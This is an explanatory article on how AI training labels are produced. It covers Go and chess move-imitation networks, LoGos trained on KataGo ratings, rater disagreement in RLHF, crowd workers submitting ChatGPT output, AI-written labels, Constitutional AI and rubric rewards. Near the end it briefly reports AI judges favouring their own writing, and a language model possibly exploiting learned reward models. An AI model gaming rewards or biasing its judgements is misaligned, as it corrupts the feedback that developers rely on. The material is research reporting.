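Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of players' moves in a test, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia networks when each player was matched to the network closest to their rating. Much of the gain probably came from a better network design and from showing the model the previous seven positions, rather than from how it handles ratings.

### From 20 kyu to 9 dan

The developers of the Go program KataGo released a similar network in July 2024. It learned from human games of all ranks and periods, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*. In an example from the KataGo release notes, the network predicts that a 20-kyu player will simply follow the opponent's last stone. For a 1-dan player, it predicts moves that show a sense of good local shape. For a 9-dan player, it predicts a precise strike at a weak point, which is one of the best moves on the board.

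The network predicts the strongest players' moves less accurately because it does not read ahead as they do. Adding an ordinary search made Maia's predictions worse. *Modeling Strong and Human-like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022) instead added a penalty that keeps the search close to the moves an imitation network predicts, much as the penalty in RLHF keeps a language model close to its starting point. In both chess and Go, this search predicted strong players' moves better than imitation alone, and also played better.

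KataGo's network can also imitate professionals from a particular year, as far back as 1800. *KataGo v1.15.x*, an announcement by its developer on the Online Go forums, describes a sharp change in predicted professional openings around 2017 and 2018, when programs like AlphaGo Zero appeared. A model that pooled all the years would mix the old habits with the new ones. Professionals' recent moves are probably also less independent as evidence than they look, because so many players have studied the same few programs.

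Keeping the ranks separate is useful for teaching. *Extra Networks* suggests that a mistake is less worth reviewing if even a moderately stronger player would probably make it too. The developer also suggested estimating an unknown player's rank by multiplying, for each rank, the probabilities the network gives to that player's moves. For example, a move with a probability of 30% at 1 dan and 10% at 10 kyu triples the odds of 1 dan relative to 10 kyu.

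### LoGos and the switch to engine ratings

The developers of LoGos, a language model presented in January 2026, wanted it to choose moves and explain them in words. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* describes how they collected over 5 million games by professionals and top amateurs, but used them mainly as a source of positions. KataGo supplied the judgements, listing ten candidate moves for each of more than 10 million positions, with their win rates and likely continuations.

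Engine ratings offer more information than game records, which show only the move somebody played. KataGo rates several moves on one scale, including moves nobody tried. People would have to give around 100 million scores to produce the same ratings, and Tesauro had already found it too slow to have an expert score every move in far smaller collections. KataGo's ratings should also be more accurate than any person's, and they don't come from copying players' habits, because the KataGo project trains its main engine by self-play.

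The language model first learned from written-out versions of KataGo's analysis, mixed with worked solutions to maths and programming problems and about 100,000 human comments on Go games. It then practised choosing moves by reinforcement learning, with these rewards:

| LoGos's answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| KataGo's first choice | about 0.9 to 1 |
| KataGo's second or third choice | about 0.5 to 0.8 |
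| KataGo's fourth to tenth choice | about 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Any other move, in the right format | 0.1 |
| An answer in the wrong format | 0 |

Within each range, LoGos received a higher reward for estimating its move's win rate accurately and, when the move wasn't KataGo's first choice, for picking one nearly as good. Rewarding only KataGo's first choice, or treating its top three as equal and ignoring the rest, worked less well. The detailed ratings therefore helped in a way that a single recorded move could not have.

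Chess researchers have also switched from using players' moves as labels to using an engine's. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) used about 528 million positions from 10 million Lichess games. Stockfish had analysed every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds, and the highest-scoring move was the label.

On a test of 1,000 positions, LoGos picked one of KataGo's candidate moves 88.6% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the human-imitation network set to 9 dan. That difference could easily be due to chance. The test was also lenient, since the imitation network scored 67.4% even when set to 18 kyu, a beginner's rank.

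KataGo supplied both the training ratings and the correct answers for the test, so the test would not reveal mistakes that LoGos had learned from KataGo. *Extra Networks* mentions positions that KataGo seriously misjudged and further training to fix its blind spots. Because KataGo alone rated all 10 million positions, there were no ratings from other sources to offset its errors.

KataGo produces moves and numbers, so LoGos still needed people's comments to learn the language of Go, which has more than 600 terms for patterns on the board. More than twenty amateur players helped to grade its answers. Among 218 answers with a correct move, the graders judged 121 explanations correct, 60 ambiguous and 37 wrong. In one answer, LoGos chose a good move but called it a "star point", which is the point next to it. Some of the ambiguous explanations, such as a claim that a move built "strong positional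 influence", were too general to be useful. The reinforcement learning had rewarded only the move, the win-rate estimate and the format, because the developers knew of no language model that could interpret Go terms well enough to grade the explanations.

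## Disagreement between raters as error or as difference in values, 2015 to 2026

When two Go players disagree about a move, a strong engine can usually settle who is right, but no engine can settle whether a chatbot's joke about religion is offensive. If 60% of raters object to the joke and 40% don't, the 40% may have missed something or have different values. Some raters on both sides may also have no real opinion and have answered only because the form required it.

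### Three explanations for a split vote

Dawid and Skene's method treats disagreement as error. It assumes that every item has one right answer and that a rater who often departs from it is unreliable. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the same idea to comparisons of chatbot answers. They point out that ordinary training treats a 3–2 vote as if it were unanimous. On some tasks, seeing disagreement as error is well justified. In OpenAI's summary project, for example, the researchers agreed on nearly every comparison that they had discussed.

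*Truth Is a Lie*, a 2015 article by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, lists seven "myths" about labelling, including the beliefs that every item has one right answer and that disagreement is a sign of bad work. Raters can also disagree because a sentence is ambiguous or a category is vague. If they agree on most items but split evenly on one, the split is evidence about that item. If 40% of readers find a remark insulting, the label "not insulting" leaves out their judgement, which a chatbot's developer would want to know about.

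In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the year of Malaysia's independence as an example of a question with more than one defensible answer. Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963 from Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. The researchers had 20 Malaysians judge 107 questions, with three people deciding which of three answers to each question were acceptable. On 79% of the questions, a majority accepted each of at least two answers, so a system that keeps only the winner would discard the other acceptable answers.

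That figure is weaker evidence of different perspectives than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The result does show that people often find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice would have hidden. Participants' written reasons are better evidence that their backgrounds mattered.

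In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides assume too much, because some answers don't express a preference at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when an interviewer repeated a political question months later. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Other people have reasons for their answer but form it on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, so a different wording produces a different answer.

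In data on chatbots, Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who saw the same reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rater scored two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0 for harmfulness, although they differed only in wording. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases and by 16 to 30 points in another 12%.

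They also classified 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical answer differed by at least 15 points. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be opinions formed on the spot. This doesn't show how common non-attitudes are, since they looked only at scores that had changed. Some scores may also have changed because raters saw each answer next to as many as three others, and a plain greeting may look worse beside a better one.

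### What pooling does to a divided group

Suppose all the raters have firm preferences among three answers, with 60% ranking A over B over C and 40% ranking B over C over A. Answer A would win a majority vote against either B or C.

If every pair comes up equally often, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these raters' comparisons ranks B first, with strengths of 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

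B gets a higher strength number than A, even though A wins 60% of their comparisons, because the best fit makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. A also wins 60% of its comparisons with C, for an average of 60%. B wins only 40% against A but 100% against C, for an average of 70%. A single strength number can't show that B's extra wins all came against C, the weakest answer.

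Ranking options by their average share of wins is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank. With three options, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last. Here A averages 1.2 points per voter, B 1.4 and C 0.4. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry fit always ranks options in the same order as the Borda count if it has unlimited comparisons of evenly sampled pairs and the model can give each option any value. Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly.

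The people who run a project can therefore change the winner even when raters' preferences stay the same. If they leave out C, A beats B by 60 to 40. If they keep C but ask raters to compare A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A also wins. Raters can change the result too. If everyone in the 60% group falsely claims to prefer C to B, B's average share of wins drops to 40% and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

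B may be the right winner, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% put A last. Which answer is better for the group depends partly on how much people care, and comparisons don't record that. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for students from low-income families. If including the information takes one point of benefit from each of the 80% who don't need it and gives ten points to each of the other 20%, the average effect is a gain of 1.2 points, but the comparisons go 80 to 20 against including it.

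They also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. Scores could show how strongly people feel, but one person's ten points may not mean the same as another's, and a few people with extreme views could dominate the result.

Random slips cause much less trouble. If the variation between raters has the same shape for every answer, the Bradley–Terry order normally matches the order of average benefit. The two orders can differ when one answer divides people in a way that the others don't.

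### Who the raters are

The early RLHF projects, which usually bought one judgement per comparison, couldn't measure much of this. Several later datasets record who gave each answer.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific, a website for finding research participants, to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The sample included about 300 people each from the UK and the US, chosen to match their country's census by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants described their backgrounds and values, then held up to six conversations with chatbots: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They scored 68,371 answers in total.

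Most participants agreed that chatbots should be factual, fluent and helpful, and on average rated the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed far more about whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, where the average rating was 54 and answers were spread across the scale. Background had some effect on what people chose to discuss, but every common topic attracted people of many backgrounds.

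PRISM is useful for studying individuals, and *PRISM-X* (2026) uses it in experiments on adapting models to particular users. PRISM is less useful for comparing groups, because participants wrote their own prompts and only one person scored each answer. If Brazilians give lower scores than Britons, they may have stricter standards or have asked harder questions. The sample also leans towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

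DICES, by contrast, has many people judge the same conversation. *DICES Dataset* (2023) presents it as a way to study how different populations judge chatbot safety. Its larger set has 990 conversations, most of them attempts to provoke a chatbot, and 173 raters balanced by gender and between the US and India, according to *SimBench* (2025). Each question has about 72 answers. Raters look for harmful content, bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of safety policy, and the dataset treats their differences as diversity rather than bias, as *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) notes.

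Even 72 answers per conversation are few once they are divided by country. With 36 people from each country, a gap of less than about 24 percentage points on one conversation could easily be chance. Smaller differences show up only in averages over many conversations.

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured how much raters' backgrounds affect judgements of harm. They had 100 people score the same 150 prompts, most of them borderline, from 0 to 100. People who had experienced more online abuse or used social media more gave higher scores, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation had no clear effect on their own.

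Raters' personal traits, such as gender, politics and education, explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the statistical model allowed them to interact. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%. The gap is partly because some prompts were harmless and others extremely dangerous, which left less of the variation for raters' traits to explain. Even so, these traits are poor predictors of how someone will score a prompt. Li and colleagues found that models predicted harm scores better when they were adapted to each individual.

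Countries also mattered less than individuals in the largest of these projects, Meta's Community Alignment. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and picked one of four answers to each. The answers reflected different values, for example more religious or more secular ones, or more emphasis on self-expression or on security. On these two dimensions, people differed widely within each country, but the differences between countries were small.

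The researchers then put the same requests to 21 language models. In English, all the models leaned towards secular answers and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the people surveyed. This limits what models can learn from raters, who choose among answers that models write. Someone who has lost a relative may want a reply that draws on their faith, but can't choose one if all four are secular. When the researchers drew four answers independently from a model, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. When they asked the model to write four answers with different values together, the figure rose to 60%.

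Models trained on independently drawn answers barely shifted towards the values that the researchers wanted to teach, whether the answers came from one model or from 21. Models trained on the more varied answers beat the original models around 70–90% of the time. An AI judge both picked the preferred answers and graded the results, so the experiment tests whether models could learn the preferences, not whether people liked the outcome.

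Meta collected the dataset by having raters compare varied answers. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries, and two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Raters earned $28 to $90 an hour. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can directly see how people in a group disagree.

### Does filtering remove noise or people?

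If some answers are non-attitudes, one response is to drop the raters who give them. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on the PluriHarms scores. They sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and counted raters as inconsistent if their scores varied a lot within a theme compared with a random selection of their own scores.

The more consistent half of the raters, whose scores varied less, gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix describes a simulation in which five raters at a time judged each prompt. Using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is close to the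 reported figure, so dropping the inconsistent raters may have flipped only about 11%. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary prompts, because PluriHarms was built to include many borderline ones.

This measure of consistency is questionable because a single theme can include both a parent's question about keeping children safe and a request for help in harming them. A rater who scores every prompt in the theme at 90 looks perfectly consistent, while a careful rater who gives the parent's question 5 and the harmful request 100 looks inconsistent. This might partly explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter.

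Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so filtering out inconsistent raters wouldn't disproportionately exclude a particular age group or political party. But it would remove many of the more permissive raters, whose permissiveness may be sincere. The researchers didn't test whether filtering produces a better reward model.

Showing raters the same item twice is a fairer test, because it compares each rater's two answers with each other. Someone with unusual but stable tastes passes it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also recommend an "unsure" option, so that people without an opinion don't have to invent one. Neither measure detects raters who consistently interpret a word differently from each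 other, such as one who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean comforting.

### Four kinds of remedy

Different methods for handling disagreement can produce different winners from the same votes. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which 60% of raters rank the options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Where a method needs scores, each rater's first choice gets two points and their second choice gets one.

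| Method | Winner |
|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model | B |
| Estimating each rater's reliability | A |
| Predicting a range of scores and judging by the low end | B |
| A separate reward model for each group | A for the 60%, B for the 40% |
| Choosing what is best for the least satisfied group | B |
| Majority vote on each pair | A |

Estimating each rater's reliability puts the minority at the greatest disadvantage. The 40% of raters in the minority differ from the majority on two of the three pairs, so a method like Dawid and Skene's estimates that they are right only a third of the time and that the majority is always right.

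Huang and colleagues' method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), first estimates an error table for each rater and the most likely verdict on each pair, which can be a tie. It then drops the ties and gives the remaining pairs more weight in training when reliable raters agree on them. With five equally reliable raters and the standard form of the weighting formula, a pair gets a weight of 0.88 if the raters vote 5–0 and 0.51 if they vote 3–2.

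The method was tested on two collections of over 10,000 pairs each. With Llama 3 8B and direct preference optimisation, the win rate on ArenaHard rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. With Qwen2.5 7B and another training method, the length-corrected win rate on a different benchmark rose from 73% to 80%. Most of the other gains were smaller, and a few results got slightly worse. The share of pairs classed as ties rose from 12% to 29% in one collection and to 32% in the other, so the method discards many of the pairs on which people disagree.

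One of the collections didn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated the first judgement listed for every pair as one person's work, the second as another's, and so on. RGPO helped on this collection too, which suggests that some of its benefit doesn't come from knowing which raters are reliable. The benchmarks compare models by overall win rate, so they wouldn't measure whether the trained models had become worse for people in the minority.

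Siththaranjan and colleagues built a reward model that predicts an average and a spread of scores for each answer, instead of a single score. A cautious developer can then rank answers by the low end of the range. Suppose one answer has an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, and another has 0.5 and 0.2. The first has the higher average, but its lowest 1% of scores fall below −1.3, compared with about 0 for the second, so the cautious developer would rank the second higher.

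They tested two versions on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The models weren't told which question the raters had answered. The test used prompts that trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one:

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched raters on helpfulness |
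|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on both kinds of data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, judged by the average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, judged by the low end | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Probabilities for a set of possible scores, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from being cautious, since predicting a range without caution made results slightly worse. Caution lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two percentage points. It suits safety, where a divisive answer may be dangerous, but on other subjects it would favour bland answers that nobody dislikes. The experiment did not use the reward model to train a chatbot.

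Separate reward models for different groups avoid a compromise when each group can have its own chatbot, but developers still have to combine the models if everyone shares one. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, is designed to serve the least satisfied group as well as possible. Another method from that year gives more weight during training to whichever groups the model is serving worst.

The main drawback of training a separate reward model for each group is that each model gets less data. Judging by how accuracy grew with data in OpenAI's summary project, splitting the comparisons equally among ten groups would lower each model's accuracy by about 3.7 percentage points. Each model would have to match its group's tastes well enough to make up for that loss. The PluriHarms and Community Alignment results suggest that groups based on country or demographic traits often won't reflect their members'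 tastes well.

Voting rules make the choice between A and B explicit. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, have compared such rules for centuries. A rule that picks the option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote would choose A, but it has no winner when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more possible winners, any rule that doesn't use chance or let one voter decide can reward a dishonest vote.

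Voting also requires several people to rank the same answers, but nobody has ranked the new answers a chatbot writes. Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids this problem by predicting how each rater would label a new item. The developer must choose the make-up of the jury, for example half women and half men, and the system combines the members' predicted votes. The accuracy of those predictions depends on the data about each member.

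### What the raters are there to do

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right way to handle disagreement depends on why a company consults raters. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide, as representatives of the public.

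| Purpose | Suitable raters | Meaning of disagreement | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Error | One verdict per item |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Mostly error | One verdict per item |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Part of what the designers want to measure | Keep the percentages |
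| Decide with authority | A random, representative sample | A conflict to settle fairly | A rule that people can accept as legitimate |

InstructGPT is Coyne's clearest example of extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected raters who agreed with them. Coyne places jury learning under authority and Anthropic's assistant under evidence, because Anthropic's raters mostly decided for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful.

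RGPO and similar methods suit the first two purposes. A rater who keeps making mistakes when checking a medicine's dosage should count for less. But when a company wants to know whether people find a swear word offensive, weighting raters by their agreement with the majority distorts the answer. Gold questions cause the same problem, since a rater can't be wrong about being offended.

How to treat raters with no firm opinion also depends on the purpose of the ratings. Random answers are useless as evidence about a dosage, and they add noise to a survey of public opinion. But elections don't exclude voters who change their minds from week to week. If raters have authority, as voters do, a company would need a much stronger reason to remove the inconsistent ones, especially when removing them makes the verdicts stricter.

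Coyne accepts that a group of raters has authority only if it represents the public and the company agrees to be bound by its decisions, which companies seldom state explicitly. Otherwise, a company could select raters who agreed with its staff and then claim that the public had chosen its chatbot's behaviour. Coyne warns that this would make the company look less responsible for any harm than it was.

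Most products need more than one kind of judgement, so Coyne recommends collecting separate training data for each kind of question. Designers would decide on tone, knowledgeable people would check facts, and a representative group would decide how a chatbot should handle political controversy. This would cost more, and someone would have to decide which group should answer each question. Coyne's example of a question for the public is whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. The winner is a matter of fact, so a developer could just as reasonably send that question to the people who check facts. Coyne also leaves open how much weight each kind of judgement should have when they conflict, and suggests that designers or the public could decide this too, or that it could be based on evidence.

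## AI-written labels, paid experts and the closing of Mechanical Turk, 2023 to 2026

Coyne's plan of sending each question to the right people works only if those people give their own answers. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, requesters could no longer assume they did. A worker paid per summary could paste the text into a chatbot and submit its output. Requesters could also ask the chatbot instead of a worker. AI companies increasingly paid people only for judgements that chatbots couldn't yet make well.

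### Summaries that ChatGPT wrote

A much-quoted estimate comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around June 1, 2023, they paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words, and got 46 usable summaries from 44 workers. An earlier study had set the same task before ChatGPT existed, so people had certainly written its summaries. The researchers trained a classifier to tell 128 of these from 320 summaries that ChatGPT had produced from the workers' instructions. It was right 97% of the time on abstracts it hadn't seen in training.

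The estimate depends on the probability threshold. The classifier gave 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) a better than even chance of being AI-written, and 15 of them (33%) a chance above 98%. With so few summaries, the margins of error run from 20% to 61%. Keystroke logs support the result. Five workers typed everything themselves, and the classifier marked all five summaries as human. All 15 summaries above the 98% threshold involved pasting, and most had little text in common with the original abstract.

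The researchers deliberately picked a task that is tedious for people and easy for ChatGPT. The result is therefore weak evidence about quicker jobs, such as choosing the better of two photos.

Some of the same researchers repeated the task on Prolific a month later and again found that about a third of the summaries were AI-written. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) report in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* that they then reduced the estimated share from 28% to 16% by telling workers directly not to use AI and showing the abstract as an image, which prevents copying. Only 11 of the 31 workers caught by the most reliable signs, such as pasted parts of ChatGPT's web page, admitted using AI.

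The AI-written summaries kept more of the abstracts' key terms than the human ones (40% against 31%), but they were much more alike. A requester who reads them one at a time sees good work. The loss appears only when the summaries are combined, because averaging relies on raters making different mistakes.

### Estimates from 1% to 84%

Later studies disagree widely about how common the problem is:

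| Platform and task | Sign of AI use | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, all kinds of study | workers' ChatGPT histories | 1% of submissions |
| Prolific, survey about drones | pasting, or the worker's own admission | 8% of people |
| Mechanical Turk, same survey | pasting, or the worker's own admission | 84% of people |
| Prolific, survey with hidden tests | failing any of five tests | 6% of people |
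| Mechanical Turk, same survey | failing any of five tests | 41% of people |

The lowest figure is from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with the times of 712,930 submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, since three quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, or lower, since everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

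The drone survey in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) had only about 50 people on each platform, but the gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together or using several accounts.

The hidden tests are designed to detect AI agents, programs that fill in an entire survey. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) ran the tests on seven platforms in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* recruited 5,200 people from ten. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), this second study estimated that 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk came from chatbots and found very few on nearly all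 the other platforms. The studies measured different things, but all three reported far higher figures for Mechanical Turk than for Prolific or most other platforms.

Xu and Malkin also asked their survey participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 participants flagged for AI use, 16 named a scientist, and six of those chose Alan Turing. Only one of the 153 others named a scientist. A requester who took these answers at face value would conclude that a third of the flagged group admired scientists, although most of them had got their answers from similar chatbots.

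The Dawid–Skene method could make this worse. Workers who consult the same chatbot give matching answers, so the method would rate them as especially reliable, as it does people who copy from each other.

### Which checks work

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers. The most common clues were writing style and suspiciously fast work, each mentioned by 28 researchers. Speed may be a poor clue, because the flagged participants in Xu and Malkin's survey took longer than the others (a median of about ten minutes, compared with six), although that difference could be due to chance.

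Comprehension questions were more useful than expected for detecting chatbot use. Chatbots answer them easily, but only 67% of the flagged participants got Xu and Malkin's question right, compared with 91% of the others. The flagged participants probably used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them.

Zhang and colleagues tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people they had met in person. Some tests caught hardly any agents, and others flagged more than 16% of the people. The five that worked included checks for unnatural typing and instructions in transparent text, which a program reads but a person can't see. Of the people, 2.4% failed any of the five, while every commercial agent working from a simple prompt failed at least one.

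The tests never caught an agent built with full knowledge of them, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, so nobody would profit from using it. That protection disappears when the pay is higher, as it is for expert work.

None of this reliably catches a person who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then clicks that answer. About half of the affected submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data involved choices, ratings or exact answers, but Prolific's AI detector checks only open-ended text. Workers also ran little risk of rejection, since researchers approved 99.6% of the submissions completed with ChatGPT's help, including all 60 for which the instructions clearly banned AI.

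### AI labels compared with human ones

Instead of paying workers who might use ChatGPT, requesters could use it themselves for less money. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, had ChatGPT sort 6,183 tweets and news articles by features such as topic and stance. On average, it was about 25 percentage points more accurate than Mechanical Turk workers, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

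"Accurate" here meant matching labels that trained research assistants had agreed on, so the test could not have shown ChatGPT to be better than the assistants. ChatGPT's labels were also more consistent than the assistants', but its consistency was measured between two runs of the same model and theirs between two different people, and two runs can match because both make the same mistake.

Törnberg (2023) avoided the first problem by using tweets from US politicians, whose party is on record. GPT-4 guessed the party more accurately than crowd workers or experts did.

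*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covers harder material than earlier work. It examines how research papers describe their raters, using 26 details about each labelling task. Twelve academics recorded these details for 72 tasks, at a cost of about €6,300 in staff time, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored 0.606 against the agreed answers on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa. The academics' agreement with each other before the discussions was 0.585.

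That comparison favours the model, because the model was compared with a corrected answer key and the people were compared with each other. Two people who make independent mistakes will agree with each other less than either agrees with the key. But Kunilovskaya and colleagues also compared the model with individual academics' answers, and it again did about as well as a person.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers matched those of human judges 85% of the time when ties were left out, while the human judges agreed with each other 81% of the time. A single model is least suited to questions on which people legitimately differ. It can predict the most common answer, but Meta's survey showed that models tend to favour a narrower range of values than people do.

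Comparisons between AI and human labels also need human labels that people really made. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) tested AI labels of election posts against those of 34 Mechanical Turk workers, all with approval rates above 95% and over 1,000 approved tasks. They did the work in late September 2025, weeks after Xu and Malkin had flagged 84% of a group selected by similar criteria. Workers have less reason to use a chatbot when picking labels than when writing answers. But if some did use one, part of the agreement between "human" and AI labels would be agreement between chatbots.

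### Written principles in place of raters

A model's judgements can also train another model, or a later version of itself. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known form of this method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They used AI judgements only for harmlessness and kept human raters for helpfulness. The training data had about 183,000 comparisons by AI and 135,000 by people.

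For each AI comparison, the system shows a language model a request, two answers and one of 16 written principles, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer. The model replies A or B. The system records the probability the model gave each letter, as well as its choice, and a reward model learns to match these probabilities. If the model gives A a probability of 80%, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' rewards is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4.

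When the researchers had the model reason step by step before choosing, its probabilities were almost always close to 0% or 100%. They therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the gap below about 0.4. They also found that using many principles instead of one made the reward model more robust. This resembles asking several raters, except that the same model applies every principle.

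*RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI and human feedback. People preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback to those from the starting model 71% of the time. For a model trained on human feedback, the figure was 73%. When people compared summaries from the two trained models with each other, the models tied.

AI raters have biases of their own. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time when the two answers swapped places. Developers can cancel out most of this bias by asking twice, in both orders, and averaging. A model's preference for its own writing is harder to remove because it is present in either order. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. Models that were better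 at recognising their own text favoured it more.

A reward model trained on such judgements will reward text that resembles the judge's own writing, and a new model trained on those rewards may judge the next round. Adding judges from other companies helps less than it seems to, because Kohli's nine models were equivalent to about two independent raters.

### From choosing answers to writing rubrics

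As chatbots improved, ordinary raters found it harder to tell which of two answers was better, especially in medicine, law or programming. AI companies turned to suppliers such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit people with professional experience or advanced degrees. Bianet, a Turkish news site, reports that Mercor's revenue before paying its contractors reached an annual rate of about $2 billion by June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier. Scale AI's *About* page lists totals of 15 billion human decisions and $1 billion paid to contributors, or about seven cents a decision if both figures cover the same work.

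The specialists' tasks also changed, and many now write a problem together with a way to check any answer to it, such as a worked solution with a final answer for a maths problem, or a set of tests that a correct program must pass for a programming problem. A computer can then give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) largely this way. It avoided learned reward models for this stage because the language model might find ways to exploit them.

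Most professional questions have no single final answer, so the expert writes a rubric, a list of specific criteria with points attached. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a toddler. A doctor might write:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Asks for the child's weight | +5 |
| Gives the maximum number of doses in a day | +4 |
| Explains when to see a doctor | +3 |
| Recommends aspirin as an alternative | −8 |

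An AI grader checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward is

reward = points earned / total positive points

An answer that asks for the weight and explains when to see a doctor gets 8/12, or 0.67. If it also recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children, it gets 0. During training, the language model writes several answers to the same question, and those with above-average rewards become more likely.

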